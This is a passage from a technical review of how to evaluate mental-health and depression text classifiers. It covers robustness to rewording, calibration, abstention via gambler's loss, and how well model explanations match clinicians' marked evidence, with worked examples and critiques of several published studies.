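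Compression can have a larger effect. To save memory, Alkaeed and colleagues ran their main tests with each model's weights stored in 4 bits, then repeated them at 16 bits for eight of the larger models. Most flip rates barely changed, but LLaMA3.1-8B's on DiagnosisQA rose from 0.03 at 16 bits to 0.07 at 4 bits, and its worst-case instability rose from 12% to 20%. Qwen2.5-7B's worst-case instability on MedQA was lower at 4 bits (18%) than at 16 bits (25%). Because the effect is inconsistent, a hospital that plans to run a compressed model should test the compressed version.

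Joshi and colleagues suggest combining a model's answers to several versions of the same query, which requires no training. In the four-post example, a majority vote over the ten variants would correctly label post A "signs of depression", even though three variants flipped. It would incorrectly give post B the same label. Voting reduces the effect of wording but does not correct the model's underlying errors, and running ten versions takes ten times as much computation.

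## Testing confidence and abstention

A majority vote still puts a label on every post, even when the model is close to guessing. The alternative is abstention, where the model declines to label a post and a person reads it instead. This takes staff time and reduces errors only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. An evaluator therefore has to test the confidence scores as well as the labels.

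For an encoder, confidence usually means the highest softmax probability, such as the 0.82 for the invented post. For a prompted LLM, it can mean the probability of each label's token, the share of repeated runs that agree, or a number that the model writes when prompted. The written number is the easiest to get, but it may not match the probabilities behind the label. Asking for it may also affect the label, since Arcan's models did best when they wrote the label alone. All three measures need the same tests as an encoder's probability.

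### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. To measure this, the evaluator groups posts into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (posts in bin / all posts) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The classifier in the first section's confusion matrix labelled 85 of 100 posts correctly. Suppose its confidence scores looked like this:

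| Bin | Posts | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 40 | 0.99 | 39 | 0.975 | 0.015 |
| High | 25 | 0.95 | 22 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 20 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Lowest | 15 | 0.70 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.015 + 0.25 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.10 ≈ 0.07. The model is overconfident in every bin. The result depends partly on the choice of bins, because overconfidence on some posts in a wide bin can cancel out underconfidence on others.

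Temperature scaling, which divides all the model's scores by a constant before the softmax, can often reduce calibration error. Dividing the invented post's scores of 2.0 and 0.5 by 2 lowers the confidence from 0.82 to 0.68. With two labels, this never changes a label or the order of the posts by confidence, so it can't improve the choice of which posts to hand over. A model that was right on 85% of posts and gave every label a confidence of 0.85 would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding when to abstain.

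### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of posts that the model labels, and risk is the share of those labels that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes as the model hands over more posts, starting with the least confident. For the 100 posts:

| Posts handed over | Coverage | Errors among the posts kept | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15 of 100 | 15.0% |
| Lowest bin | 85% | 9 of 85 | 10.6% |
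| Lowest two bins | 65% | 4 of 65 | 6.2% |
| Lowest three bins | 40% | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

The risk would stay near 15% if the model handed over posts at random, and it would reach zero at 85% coverage if the model handed over all its errors first. The example falls between these two cases, because a clinician who reads the first 15 posts finds 6 of the 15 errors.

At low coverage, such a curve is based on very few errors. One error in 40 posts gives a 95% interval for the error rate of about 0.1% to 13%. The type of error also matters. If the one remaining error is a post about suicide that the model missed with 0.99 confidence, no practical cutoff would send it to a person. Evaluators should therefore plot missed cases separately from false alarms. They should also choose the cutoff on different posts from those they use to report the risk.

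### Gambler's loss

Cutoffs like these work on any model that has a confidence score. *Deep Gamblers* (2019) instead trains the model to abstain, by adding an extra output to the m labels and using a loss based on the mathematics of betting.

Imagine a gambler at a race with m horses who splits their money among the horses and keeps some in reserve. A winning bet pays back o times the stake. If the gambler bets a share b of the money on the winner and keeps a share r, the race multiplies their money by o × b + r. Over many races these factors multiply together, so the gambler does best in the long run by maximising the average logarithm of the factor. In a classifier, the labels are the horses, the probability of each label is the bet, and the probability of the "abstain" output is the reserve. All m + 1 probabilities add up to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm:

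gambler's loss = −log(o × probability of the correct label + probability of abstaining)

The payoff o determines how confident a model must be to bet on a label rather than abstain. A little money moved from the reserve to a label returns, on average, o times the label's chance of being right for each unit moved, so the first bet is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 1/o. The threshold is 0.67 for a payoff of 1.5 and 0.83 for a payoff of 1.2. A model that correctly judged the invented post 82% likely to show signs of depression would therefore bet on that label at a payoff of 1.5 but keep all its money in reserve at 1.2.

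The same threshold explains why *Deep Gamblers* restricts the payoff to between 1 and m, the number of labels. At a payoff of 1 or less, no bet can beat the reserve. The most likely label always has a probability of at least 1/m, so at a payoff above m, betting on it would always beat the reserve. Even within the allowed range, a low payoff can make the model learn to abstain on every input.

The model can split its bet between a label and abstaining, so it also needs a rule for when to hand over a post. If the payoff, o, is 1.5 and "signs of depression" has an 82% chance of being correct, the best split puts 0.46 on that label and 0.54 on abstaining. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives a rule that accepts the label if o times its share of the bet exceeds the share on abstaining. Here 1.5 × 0.46 = 0.69, which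 exceeds 0.54, so the model labels the post. An evaluator who wants a particular coverage can instead rank posts by the share on abstaining and hand over those with the highest values.

*Deep Gamblers* tested the method on images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error rate fell from 6.12% when the model classified every image to 0.52% when it classified 75% of them. The quarter it declined to classify must therefore have contained about 94% of the original errors.

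### WellDunn's results before any abstention

Mohammadi and colleagues retrained the seven encoders in WellDunn with gambler's loss, but their paper prints the formula without the payoff:

loss = −Σ yᵢ log(ŷᵢ + g)

Here yᵢ is 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise, ŷᵢ is the model's output for that label, and g is the abstain output. Leaving out the payoff sets it to 1, and a model can then do no better than abstain on every post. The retrained models did learn to classify, so the experiments probably used a higher payoff. Anyone who implemented the formula as printed would train a different model from the ones tested.

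The table shows F1 at full coverage, when the models still had to label every post.

| Encoder | MultiWD (six labels), ordinary loss | MultiWD, gambler's loss | WellXplain, ordinary loss | WellXplain, gambler's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| XLNet | 0.88 | 0.71 or 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| ERNIE | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
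| MentalBERT | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| PsychBERT | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

(The paper's main text and appendix disagree about XLNet.)

In WellDunn's worst case, BERT's F1 on MultiWD fell by 34 points. It fell 30 points, to 0.64, before BERT abstained on any posts, and abstaining on a quarter of them lowered it by only another 4 points, to 0.60. On WellXplain, the new loss function helped five of the seven encoders.

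The most likely reason for the difference is that gambler's loss assumes each post has one correct label. This is true of WellXplain, but a MultiWD post can have several. If the outputs must sum to 1, three correct labels can't all have a probability above one third, and a cutoff of 0.5 could miss all of them. BERT's scores fit this explanation, with recall (0.62) below precision (0.72) under gambler's loss, while both were 0.95 under the ordinary loss. Merging the six labels into four, which leaves fewer correct labels per post, also raised BERT's F1 under gambler's loss to 0.82. But merging them into three lowered F1 for all seven encoders to between 0.58 and 0.60, which this doesn't explain.

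The starting F1 of 0.94 is also unusually high. Garg and colleagues, who created MultiWD, reported an F1 of 0.77 for their BERT baseline. The two teams may have split the data or averaged F1 differently, so the size of the drop is less certain than the fact that F1 fell.

### Why F1 fell on WellXplain

On WellXplain, BERT's F1 under gambler's loss fell from 0.82 at full coverage to 0.62 at 75% coverage, even though abstaining on the least certain posts should have raised it. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the drop to high abstention and the small dataset. But having fewer predictions makes a score noisier without systematically lowering it, and the scores of all seven encoders fell by a similar amount.

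One possible explanation is a scoring error. If the evaluation counted every abstention as a wrong answer, F1 would be roughly 0.82 multiplied by 0.75, or about 0.62. Readers can check this at other levels of coverage in the paper's appendix. The last column shows 0.82 multiplied by the coverage.

| Coverage | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if abstentions counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
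| 95% | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 85% | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The match at 75% looks like a coincidence. If abstentions counted as errors, abstaining could not raise recall, yet BERT's recall edged up to 0.86 at 85% coverage and RoBERTa's rose from 0.85 to 0.87. BERT's accuracy also stayed at 0.92 throughout, but it could not have exceeded 0.75 if a quarter of the posts had counted as wrong. The accuracy is weaker evidence than the recall because 0.92 is suspiciously high beside an F1 of 0.82 and may be an average over separate yes-or-no decisions for each class.

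A better explanation is that the models abstained on nearly every post from one of the four classes. With fewer posts left in that class, the same few false alarms would make up a larger share of the predictions for it, lowering precision while recall held steady. Once no posts remained, common scoring software would give the class a zero and still average over all four classes. The scores fit this explanation, since three quarters of 0.82 is about 0.62, and the drop in recall from 0.86 to 0.61 is almost exactly one class's share of the average.

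This remains an inference from the scores, and counting the kept posts in each class would settle it. If it is right, the drop in F1 doesn't mean that BERT labelled the remaining posts any worse, but the abstention still failed in a way that would matter in a clinic. For example, if a depression classifier declined nearly every post about sleep, a person would have to read those posts instead. Evaluators should report coverage for each class as well as overall.

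### Confidence across rewrites

None of these results shows what happens to confidence when a patient words the same facts differently. Alkaeed and colleagues measured this in their 16 small models with a quantity they call confidence variation. For a post p with n variants, it is

ΔC(p) = (1/n) × Σ |confidence on p − confidence on variant|

where confidence is the probability of whichever label the model chose. Suppose a classifier labels the invented post "signs of depression" with a confidence of 0.82. It gives four variants the same label, at 0.85, 0.79, 0.76 and 0.88, and labels a fifth "no signs" at 0.60. The differences are 0.03, 0.03, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.22, so ΔC is 0.08.

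The formula understates the change on the fifth variant. The probability of "signs of depression" fell from 0.82 to 0.40, a change of 0.42, but ΔC is only 0.22 because it compares confidence in two different labels. If the output switched from "signs" at 0.55 to "no signs" at 0.55, ΔC would be zero. An evaluator should also track the probability of the original label.

Average ΔC ranged from 0.04 to 0.09 across the models Alkaeed and colleagues tested. It was almost unrelated to the flip rate on DiagnosisQA and only modestly related to it on MedQA. On DiagnosisQA, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B had an average ΔC of 0.04 and changed its answer on 13% of rewrites, while LLaMA3.1-8B had a higher average ΔC of 0.06 but changed its answer on 7%. The formula's blind spot may partly explain these weak relationships. Still, a model may change its answers often even when its confidence barely moves, so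 ΔC can't replace the flip rate.

Medical training changed ΔC with a p-value below 0.05 in six of the 14 comparisons, but changed the flip rate at that level in only one. Three of the six differences in ΔC were increases and three were decreases, and the largest was only 0.019.

### Overconfident models

Many of the same models were also far too confident. On the original MedQA questions, Mistral-7B had an average confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.38, and Qwen2.5-3B had 0.90 and 0.40. Calibration error is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so Mistral-7B's was at least 0.53. Meditron3-8B was underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.59. On DiagnosisQA, LLaMA3.1-8B's average confidence and accuracy were both 0.80, although overconfidence on some questions could have offset underconfidence on others.

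Across the 16 models, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.41 on DiagnosisQA and 0.18 on MedQA. With so few models, neither is clearly different from zero. These correlations compare models with each other, so they don't show whether abstention would work. That depends on whether a single model is more confident on the questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Even an overconfident model can meet this condition, and a risk-coverage curve for that model would show whether it does.

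Like the flip rates, these numbers don't carry over to depression screening. Few studies of LLMs in health care seem to measure calibration. Alkaeed and colleagues report that Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 519 such studies and found that 1.2% had measured it.

### Testing abstention on rewrites

Rewording a post can change whether the model abstains as well as which label it gives. Suppose the classifier in the earlier example abstains when its confidence is below 0.80 and passes the post to a person. It labels the original, at 0.82, but passes on three of the five variants, at 0.79, 0.76 and 0.60. One of those three is the variant whose label changed, so the wrong label never reaches the clinic. But whether a person reads the post depends on how the patient worded it.

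The evaluator should report both changes in abstention and label flips. In this example, the decision to abstain changes on three of five variants (60%), and the flip rate among the two variants that the model still labels is zero. A low flip rate is reassuring only if coverage remains high, because a model that abstains on nearly every variant has few labels left to flip.

WellDunn did not test rewrites, but its abstain outputs suggest that the first figure could be high. In one example, ERNIE's abstain output was 0.041 when it labelled a post correctly with six possible labels. It got the same post wrong with five labels, when the output was 0.068, and with four, when it was 0.066. Mohammadi and colleagues note that these values vary little and that a small shift can make a model abstain. A harmless paraphrase could therefore move a post across the cutoff.

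## Comparing explanations with clinicians' evidence

A classifier can give consistent, well-calibrated labels and still explain them badly. The most direct check is to compare its explanation with the words a clinician marked as evidence. This comparison measures agreement with the clinician, but it doesn't measure whether the explanation is faithful to how the classifier chose the label.

### Scoring highlighted words

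Suppose a model labels the invented post "signs of depression" and highlights "slept", "job", "friends" and "nothing". The clinician marked 11 words, in the phrases "haven't slept properly", "stopped seeing my friends" and "nothing feels worth doing". Precision is now the share of highlighted words that the clinician also marked, and recall is the share of the clinician's words that the model highlighted:

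precision = 3/4 = 0.75

recall = 3/11 = 0.27

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.27 / (0.75 + 0.27) = 0.40

The F1 is low mostly because the model highlighted so few words. It highlighted four, and the evidence contains 11, so its F1 could be at most 0.53. A model that highlighted all 19 words in the post would have an F1 of 0.73 (recall 1, precision 11/19), even though it hadn't distinguished the evidence from the other words.

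The precision of 0.75 is also fairly likely to arise by chance, because more than half the words in this post are evidence. Four words picked at random would include at least three of the clinician's 43% of the time. An evaluator should therefore report the scores for highlighting random words and for highlighting the whole post next to the model's score. It also helps to have the model highlight as many words as the clinician did, which makes precision, recall and F1 equal. With 11 highlights in this post, random highlighting would average 0.58 on all three.

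Clinicians usually mark whole phrases, which include words such as "my" that a model's explanation is unlikely to highlight. An evaluator can remove these words from both the clinicians' evidence and the model's explanation before comparing them, but should keep negations, because "haven't slept" describes a symptom and "slept" alone doesn't.

### Matching phrases and symptoms

A span score compares whole phrases. For each pair of phrases, the evaluator divides the number of words they share by the number of words that appear in either. Evaluators commonly count a pair as a match if the result is at least 0.5. "Slept" is one of the three words in "haven't slept properly", so that pair scores 0.33, and "friends" and "nothing" each score 0.25. No phrase matches, so the span F1 is zero.

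If any shared word counts as a match, the same four highlights match all three of the clinician's phrases, so recall is 1. A span score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states its overlap threshold.

A symptom-level score compares the symptoms named in a model's explanation with those the clinician listed, regardless of wording. The clinician's list for the invented post is sleep disturbance, social withdrawal and anhedonia. If a model's explanation names sleep disturbance, anhedonia and fatigue, it has two symptoms right, one wrong and one missing, so its symptom F1 is 0.67. This score suits written explanations, which often paraphrase the post. But it stays the same if a model names the right symptom and cites the wrong phrase for it.

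A single overlap score also doesn't show what kind of word the model highlighted by mistake. Garg and colleagues used their distinction between signs, triggers and consequences to examine what encoders attend to. In the invented post, the same breakdown would show that the one wrong highlight, "job", is a trigger, which is more useful to a developer than an F1 of 0.40.

### Attention overlap in WellDunn

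Mohammadi and colleagues compared attention with the evidence marked in WellXplain. For each post, they took the four tokens with the highest attention scores as the model's explanation. Their attention-overlap score is the share of posts where these tokens overlap the marked evidence by at least 50%.

| Model | MCC, ordinary loss | Overlap, ordinary loss | Overlap, gambler's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
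| ERNIE | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| PsychBERT | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| MentalBERT | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| XLNet | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| LLaMA | 0.56 | 0 | Not tested |
| MedAlpaca | 0.59 | 0 | Not tested |

No encoder scored above 0.28 for overlap with the evidence, and RoBERTa scored 0.00 even though its labels were among the best. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the models may choose correct labels for the wrong reasons. A general-purpose encoder had the highest overlap score, but under the ordinary loss the general-purpose encoders averaged 0.13 and the specialised ones 0.15, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that general-purpose encoders overlapped more.

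First, "at least 50%" could mean half of the four highlighted tokens or half of the marked evidence. In the invented post, highlights on "slept", "job", "friends" and "nothing" would pass under the first reading, because three of the four are marked as evidence, but fail under the second, because they cover only three of the 11 marked tokens.

The second difficulty is the length of the evidence. Mohammadi and colleagues give its average length as 25. If that means 25 tokens, four tokens can cover at most 16% of evidence of average length, and under the second reading no post with more than eight tokens of evidence could pass. But Garg counts 24 words per post, so 25 tokens of evidence would be about as long as a whole post. If the 25 is a count of characters, as Mohammadi and colleagues' average post length of 112 may also be, the evidence is only about five words long.

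Whether the scores are good or bad depends on these choices. The table shows the scores four randomly chosen words would get if every post had the average length.

| Meaning of "50%" | 25 words of evidence in a 112-word post | 5 words of evidence in a 24-word post |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the four tokens | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Half of the evidence | 0 | 0.02 |

The encoders averaged 0.14 under the ordinary loss, which is slightly worse than picking words at random under the first reading of the score and much better than random under the second. An evaluator who wants to reuse the score should check the released code for its definition and publish a random baseline with it.

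RoBERTa's score needs a separate explanation if the first reading is correct. Random words would have passed on more than 100 of the 618 test posts, while RoBERTa's most-attended tokens passed on three at most. A result that far below chance suggests that something systematic kept the clinicians' evidence out of the top four tokens. Those places could have gone to full stops or to the markers that encoders add at the start and end of a text. In that case, the score would show where RoBERTa's attention collects, but would be weak evidence of whether the model had learned the clinical content.

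XLNet's results also make it hard to interpret the overlap score as a measure of clinical understanding. Retraining the model with gambler's loss raised its overlap from 0.03 to 0.23, while its MCC at full coverage rose only from 0.78 to 0.80.

Even a well-defined overlap score would depend on who marked the evidence. WellDunn treats the phrases marked in WellXplain as expert explanations, although Garg's student annotators chose them.

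### Attention rank

Mohammadi and colleagues used a second measure, attention rank, to judge how focused each model was. Each row of an attention matrix shows how one token divides its attention among all the tokens. Singular value decomposition breaks the matrix into separate patterns, and the rank is the number of patterns needed to rebuild it. The researchers interpret a low rank as a sign that the model focuses on a small part of the text. They treat 25, their figure for the length of the evidence, as a good target for the rank.

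On WellXplain, the encoders' ranks under the ordinary loss ranged from 30 for MentalBERT to 91 for RoBERTa, and LLaMA's was 63. MedAlpaca's rank of 21 was the closest to the target, but its overlap with the evidence was zero. A model can therefore look focused, judged by its rank, without attending to anything the annotators marked.

A deeper problem with the measure is that rank can be lowest when attention is least focused, because it counts how many different patterns the rows contain. If every word in the invented post spread its attention evenly over all 19 words, the rows of the matrix would be identical and the rank would be 1. The rank would be 19 if every word attended only to itself, which is as focused as each row can be.

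Some of the reported ranks are also hard to reconcile with the set-up. Mohammadi and colleagues list 64 tokens as RoBERTa's maximum input, and a matrix for 64 tokens can't have a rank above 64. But they report ranks for RoBERTa of 91 and, under gambler's loss, 137, which must come from longer inputs or a different calculation.

In LLaMA and MedAlpaca, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the attention matrix has zeros above its diagonal and positive numbers along it. The exact rank of such a matrix always equals the number of tokens, so MedAlpaca's rank of 21 probably reflects the length of the inputs or the software's rule for treating small values as zero.

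These objections also undermine WellDunn's recommendation of ERNIE for explaining predictions with several labels. Mohammadi and colleagues favour ERNIE because its ranks on MultiWD were only 19 and 9 under the two losses. But MultiWD has no marked evidence, so the experiment does not show that ERNIE attended to the right words.

### Whether the first token explains the LLMs' zeros

The same one-way attention might help explain why LLaMA and MedAlpaca scored zero on overlap. Much of their attention may collect on the first token, whatever it is. That alone would not explain the zeros, because the first token would fill only one of the four places, and the other three could still contain evidence.

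Early tokens have a more general advantage, though. Suppose each word in the invented post divides its attention equally among itself and all the words before it. The first word receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/19 = 3.55 in total, while the last receives 1/19 = 0.05. The first word gets 67 times as much attention only because of its position. If Mohammadi and colleagues ranked tokens by the total attention they received, the top four would tend to be the first four tokens of the text.

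This would push the score towards zero but not quite to it, because some posts begin with their evidence, as the invented post does with "I haven't slept properly". If an instruction came before the post, its words would fill all four places and remove even those matches.

There is no direct evidence for any of this, but it is easy to test. An evaluator could list the positions of the top four tokens in each post, then remove the instructions and start marker and compare each word's attention with the average for its position. The evaluator would also need to specify which attention to use, because WellDunn's definition refers to "the attention matrix", but even BERT has 144 of them for each text, one for each of 12 heads in each of 12 layers. Until someone runs such a check, the zeros are weak evidence that LLMs ignore what clinicians look for.

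### Scoring written explanations of 1,017 posts

Prompted LLMs usually produce explanations in sentences, so Bolegave and Bhattacharya scored written explanations in three ways. Span recall, which they call faithfulness, is the share of the experts' phrases that appear in the explanation, allowing for small differences in wording. Symptom F1 compares the symptoms named in the explanation with those the experts chose. Coherence is a rating from 1 to 5 by GPT-4.1. The combined score divides coherence by 5, then weights the three measures at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The last column below leaves out coherence and rescales the other two weights to sum to 1.

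| Model and prompt | Span recall | Symptom F1 | Coherence | Combined | Without coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples | 0.569 | 0.626 | 4.934 | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4.1, with examples | 0.578 | 0.587 | 4.987 | 0.707 | 0.583 |
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 0.618 | 0.546 | 4.932 | 0.700 | 0.577 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no examples | 0.464 | 0.588 | 4.936 | 0.671 | 0.535 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with examples | 0.454 | 0.592 | 4.952 | 0.670 | 0.533 |

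(Gemini has no result without examples because its answers did not follow the required format.)

For GPT-4.1 without examples, the combined score is 0.3 × 0.618 + 0.4 × 0.546 + 0.3 × 4.932/5 = 0.185 + 0.218 + 0.296 = 0.700. Coherence contributes between 0.296 and 0.299 in every row, so it raises every model's score to around 0.7 but barely distinguishes between them. Without coherence, the scores are much lower and the gap between the best and worst results grows from 0.047 to 0.069, but the order stays the same.

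#### Why long explanations score well

Span recall has no penalty for quoting too much, so an explanation that copied an entire post would get a perfect score. Bolegave and Bhattacharya print the explanations of one 72-word post in which the experts marked five phrases, 31 words in all. Claude 3.7's list of relevant phrases, written without examples, quotes 62 of the 72 words. It contains all five phrases, so its recall is perfect, but its word-level precision is only 31/62 = 0.50. GPT-4.1 quotes 65 words in the same setting and also includes all five phrases.

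Length may also explain why GPT-4.1's span recall in the table fell from 0.618 to 0.578 when the prompt included examples, even though its symptom F1 rose. Bolegave and Bhattacharya note that explanations written without examples were often longer and more exploratory, which could have helped them cover more of the marked phrases. Reporting span precision, or limiting the number of words a model may quote, would show whether higher recall comes from better selection or from longer quotation.

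#### What symptom F1 misses

For the same post, the experts chose five symptoms: changes in appetite, worthlessness, difficulty concentrating, suicidal thoughts and hopelessness. Without examples, GPT-4.1 named four of them and added fatigue and anhedonia, for an F1 of 8/11 = 0.73. With examples, it dropped fatigue and scored 0.80. But the writer reported barely being able to function, so fatigue is not an absurd reading. GPT-4.1 missed difficulty concentrating both times, but none of the phrases the experts marked clearly describes it. F1 penalizes these debatable differences as much as it would an invented symptom.

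The score also can't measure whether a model linked each phrase to the right symptom, because the data stores phrases and symptoms in two separate lists. Bolegave and Bhattacharya identified the symptoms in each explanation by matching keywords, which could give a model credit for a symptom that its explanation mentions only to rule out.

#### GPT-4.1 as judge and contestant

GPT-4.1 rated both its own explanations and those of its competitors. The ratings don't show obvious favouritism, since its explanations received both the highest average, 4.987, and the lowest, 4.932. The difference between these averages amounts to only 0.003 in the combined score, so bias within that range could not have changed the ranking.

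A bigger concern is that the judge, GPT-4.1, gave nearly full marks to explanations whose symptom F1 was around 0.6. Its instructions covered fluency, conciseness and whether the explanation tied phrases to symptoms "clearly and correctly". Either it missed many errors or the experts' labels excluded many reasonable answers, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone. A better design would use a judge from a different developer and have clinicians rate a sample of the same explanations to check the judge's ratings.

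### Ratings by people

Human raters can accept a good explanation that uses different words from the reference. In a 2023 study, Yang and colleagues asked three PhD students to rate how ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and an older model, InstructGPT-3, explained whether posts showed depression or stress. The students scored each explanation from 0 to 3 on fluency, reliability (how well it supported the label), completeness and overall quality. A fourth PhD student, in quantitative psychology, examined the scores.

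On the 121 posts that ChatGPT labelled correctly, its explanations averaged almost 3 for fluency, over 2.7 for reliability and over 2.5 for completeness. InstructGPT-3 averaged below 1 for fluency and below 0.5 for completeness on the same posts. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT approached human performance depends on the rating scale, which defined a 3 as approaching human performance. The students rated only model-written explanations, so their ratings do not directly compare ChatGPT with people.

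The 42 posts that ChatGPT labelled incorrectly matter more for safety. Its explanations for these posts were about as fluent as those for the correctly labelled ones, but more than half scored below 1 for reliability. A clinician who judged the explanations by their fluency would have had little warning that the labels were wrong.

The students also agreed less than the paper's headline figure suggests. Yang and colleagues report 96.6% agreement on ChatGPT's explanations, but this counts every case in which at least two of the three students gave the same score. Choosing among the four scores at random would produce such a match 62.5% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.94 for fluency, the quality that matters least to a clinician, but 0.53 for reliability, 0.39 for completeness and 0.36 for overall quality.

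Yang and colleagues then tested whether automatic scores could replace the students. For explanations of correct labels, the best was BART-Score, which scores a text using a language model's word probabilities. Its correlation with the overall ratings was 0.43, so it accounted for about 18% of their variation. For explanations of incorrect labels, its correlation was −0.04, so it could not replace the students there.

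#### Experts' ratings and word overlap

In *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024) evaluated explanations using both word overlap and expert ratings, so the two can be compared. Before building ReDSM5, they trained and prompted models to decide whether a Reddit post showed any depressive symptom and, if so, to quote the evidence. Their data combined BDI-Sen and PsySym, two sets of posts with marked sentences, and the table shows results on the combined set.

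| Model | How they used it | Label F1 | Token F1 of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WT5 | Fine-tuned to write the label and quote evidence | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | Prompted with 60 examples | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| MentaLLaMA | Already fine-tuned on mental-health tasks, then prompted | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| MentalMistral | Fine-tuned on the same symptom data, then prompted | 0.88 | 0.14 |

GPT-3.5 scored close to WT5 on the labels but far below it on the evidence. Part of this gap may come from the form of the answers. MentaLLaMA, which Yang and colleagues built with ChatGPT-generated explanations, writes in its own words, and this lowers token F1 even if the reasoning is sound. The evidence scores also cover only posts that a model correctly flagged. WT5 flagged 209 of the 223 posts with symptoms, so its token F1 excludes the other 14.

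The evidence scores also depended heavily on which dataset's markings the model learned from. On PsySym's test posts, WT5 had a token F1 of 0.47 after training on PsySym and 0.10 after training on BDI-Sen. Its label F1 fell much less, from 0.98 to 0.87. PsySym's posts average 515 tokens but have only about one marked passage of roughly 13 tokens each, so a model that quoted a different but equally valid sentence would score close to zero.

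Three experts, two psychologists and a speech therapist, then judged WT5's 209 explanations. They counted an explanation as relevant if it gave evidence that the writer had a depressive symptom. For example, they rejected a quotation about dwelling on someone else's death, which resembles suicidal thinking but doesn't describe the writer's own symptoms. At least two of the three experts accepted 154 of the explanations (74%), so the token F1 of 0.50, which measures word overlap, probably understated how useful the quotations were.

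But the experts differed widely, accepting 73%, 53% and 77% of the explanations. All three accepted 86 explanations and rejected 25, but they disagreed on the other 98 (47%). Bao and colleagues report average pairwise agreement of 69%, but the published counts imply a Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.29, even though the experts had discussed the criteria in training sessions beforehand. If the study had used only one expert, its headline result could have been anywhere from 53% to 77%.

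### Disagreement between clinicians

This kind of disagreement limits every score in this section. Suppose a second clinician reads the invented post and marks "haven't slept", "lost my job", "stopped seeing my friends" and "nothing feels worth doing". This clinician considers the job loss relevant and leaves out "properly". The precision of the model's four highlights rises from 0.75 to 1 and their F1 from 0.40 to 0.47, although the highlights have not changed.

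The two clinicians marked 11 and 13 words, with 10 in common, so the F1 between them is 2 × 10 / (11 + 13) = 0.83. This is a more realistic target for a model than an F1 of 1. A model that scored well above 0.83 against the first clinician would probably have learned that person's habits, such as whether to include "properly".

F1 is also a better measure of agreement on phrases than kappa. *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026), which analyses statements in health videos, explains that open-ended extraction has no clearly defined true negatives, because annotators don't choose from a fixed list of phrases. It therefore reports pairwise F1 for the extracted statements (0.93) and kappa for the labels annotators later assigned to them.

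An evaluator could get around this by calculating kappa word by word, but the result would depend on how much irrelevant text surrounds the evidence. Kappa is 0.55 for the two clinicians and the 19-word post. If the writer added 281 words about football and neither clinician marked any of them, kappa would rise to 0.83, even though the clinicians would still disagree about the same four words and their F1 would not change.

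Some clinical concepts are harder for clinicians to agree on than others. In *Deep learning for language understanding of mental health concepts* (2018), two psychological therapists labelled the same 50 posts. Their agreement was only 61% on "thinking errors", the distorted patterns of thought that cognitive behavioural therapy addresses. A model's score on a concept like this should be interpreted alongside the clinicians' agreement on it. R and colleagues found that human raters as well as models had difficulty with ambiguous categories, so averaging over all categories can make a model's errors look more clear-cut than they are.

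An evaluator should therefore have at least two clinicians mark the evidence independently, before they see the model's explanation. The evaluator can score the model against each clinician separately and report those scores alongside the F1 between the clinicians. The therapists in the 2018 study took about a minute to label a post, so marking 170 posts might take each clinician three hours or more.

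## Testing whether highlighted words drove the prediction

A clinician can judge whether a highlighted word is good evidence, but finding out whether the classifier used that word requires an experiment. The usual experiment removes the highlighted words and measures how much the prediction changes. Interpreting the result depends partly on how the words were scored, because some scoring methods also remove words.

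### How words get their scores

A BERT-type encoder usually bases its label on a marker at the start of the text. A word's attention score is the weight that this marker gives the word, averaged over the attention heads. The score takes no extra computation because the model calculates it anyway. But it measures only how much of a word's vector went into the weighted sum, so a heavily weighted word might push the prediction towards "no signs" or have no effect. Scaled attention is meant to correct this by multiplying each weight by its gradient, the rate at which the label's score would change if the weight changed slightly.

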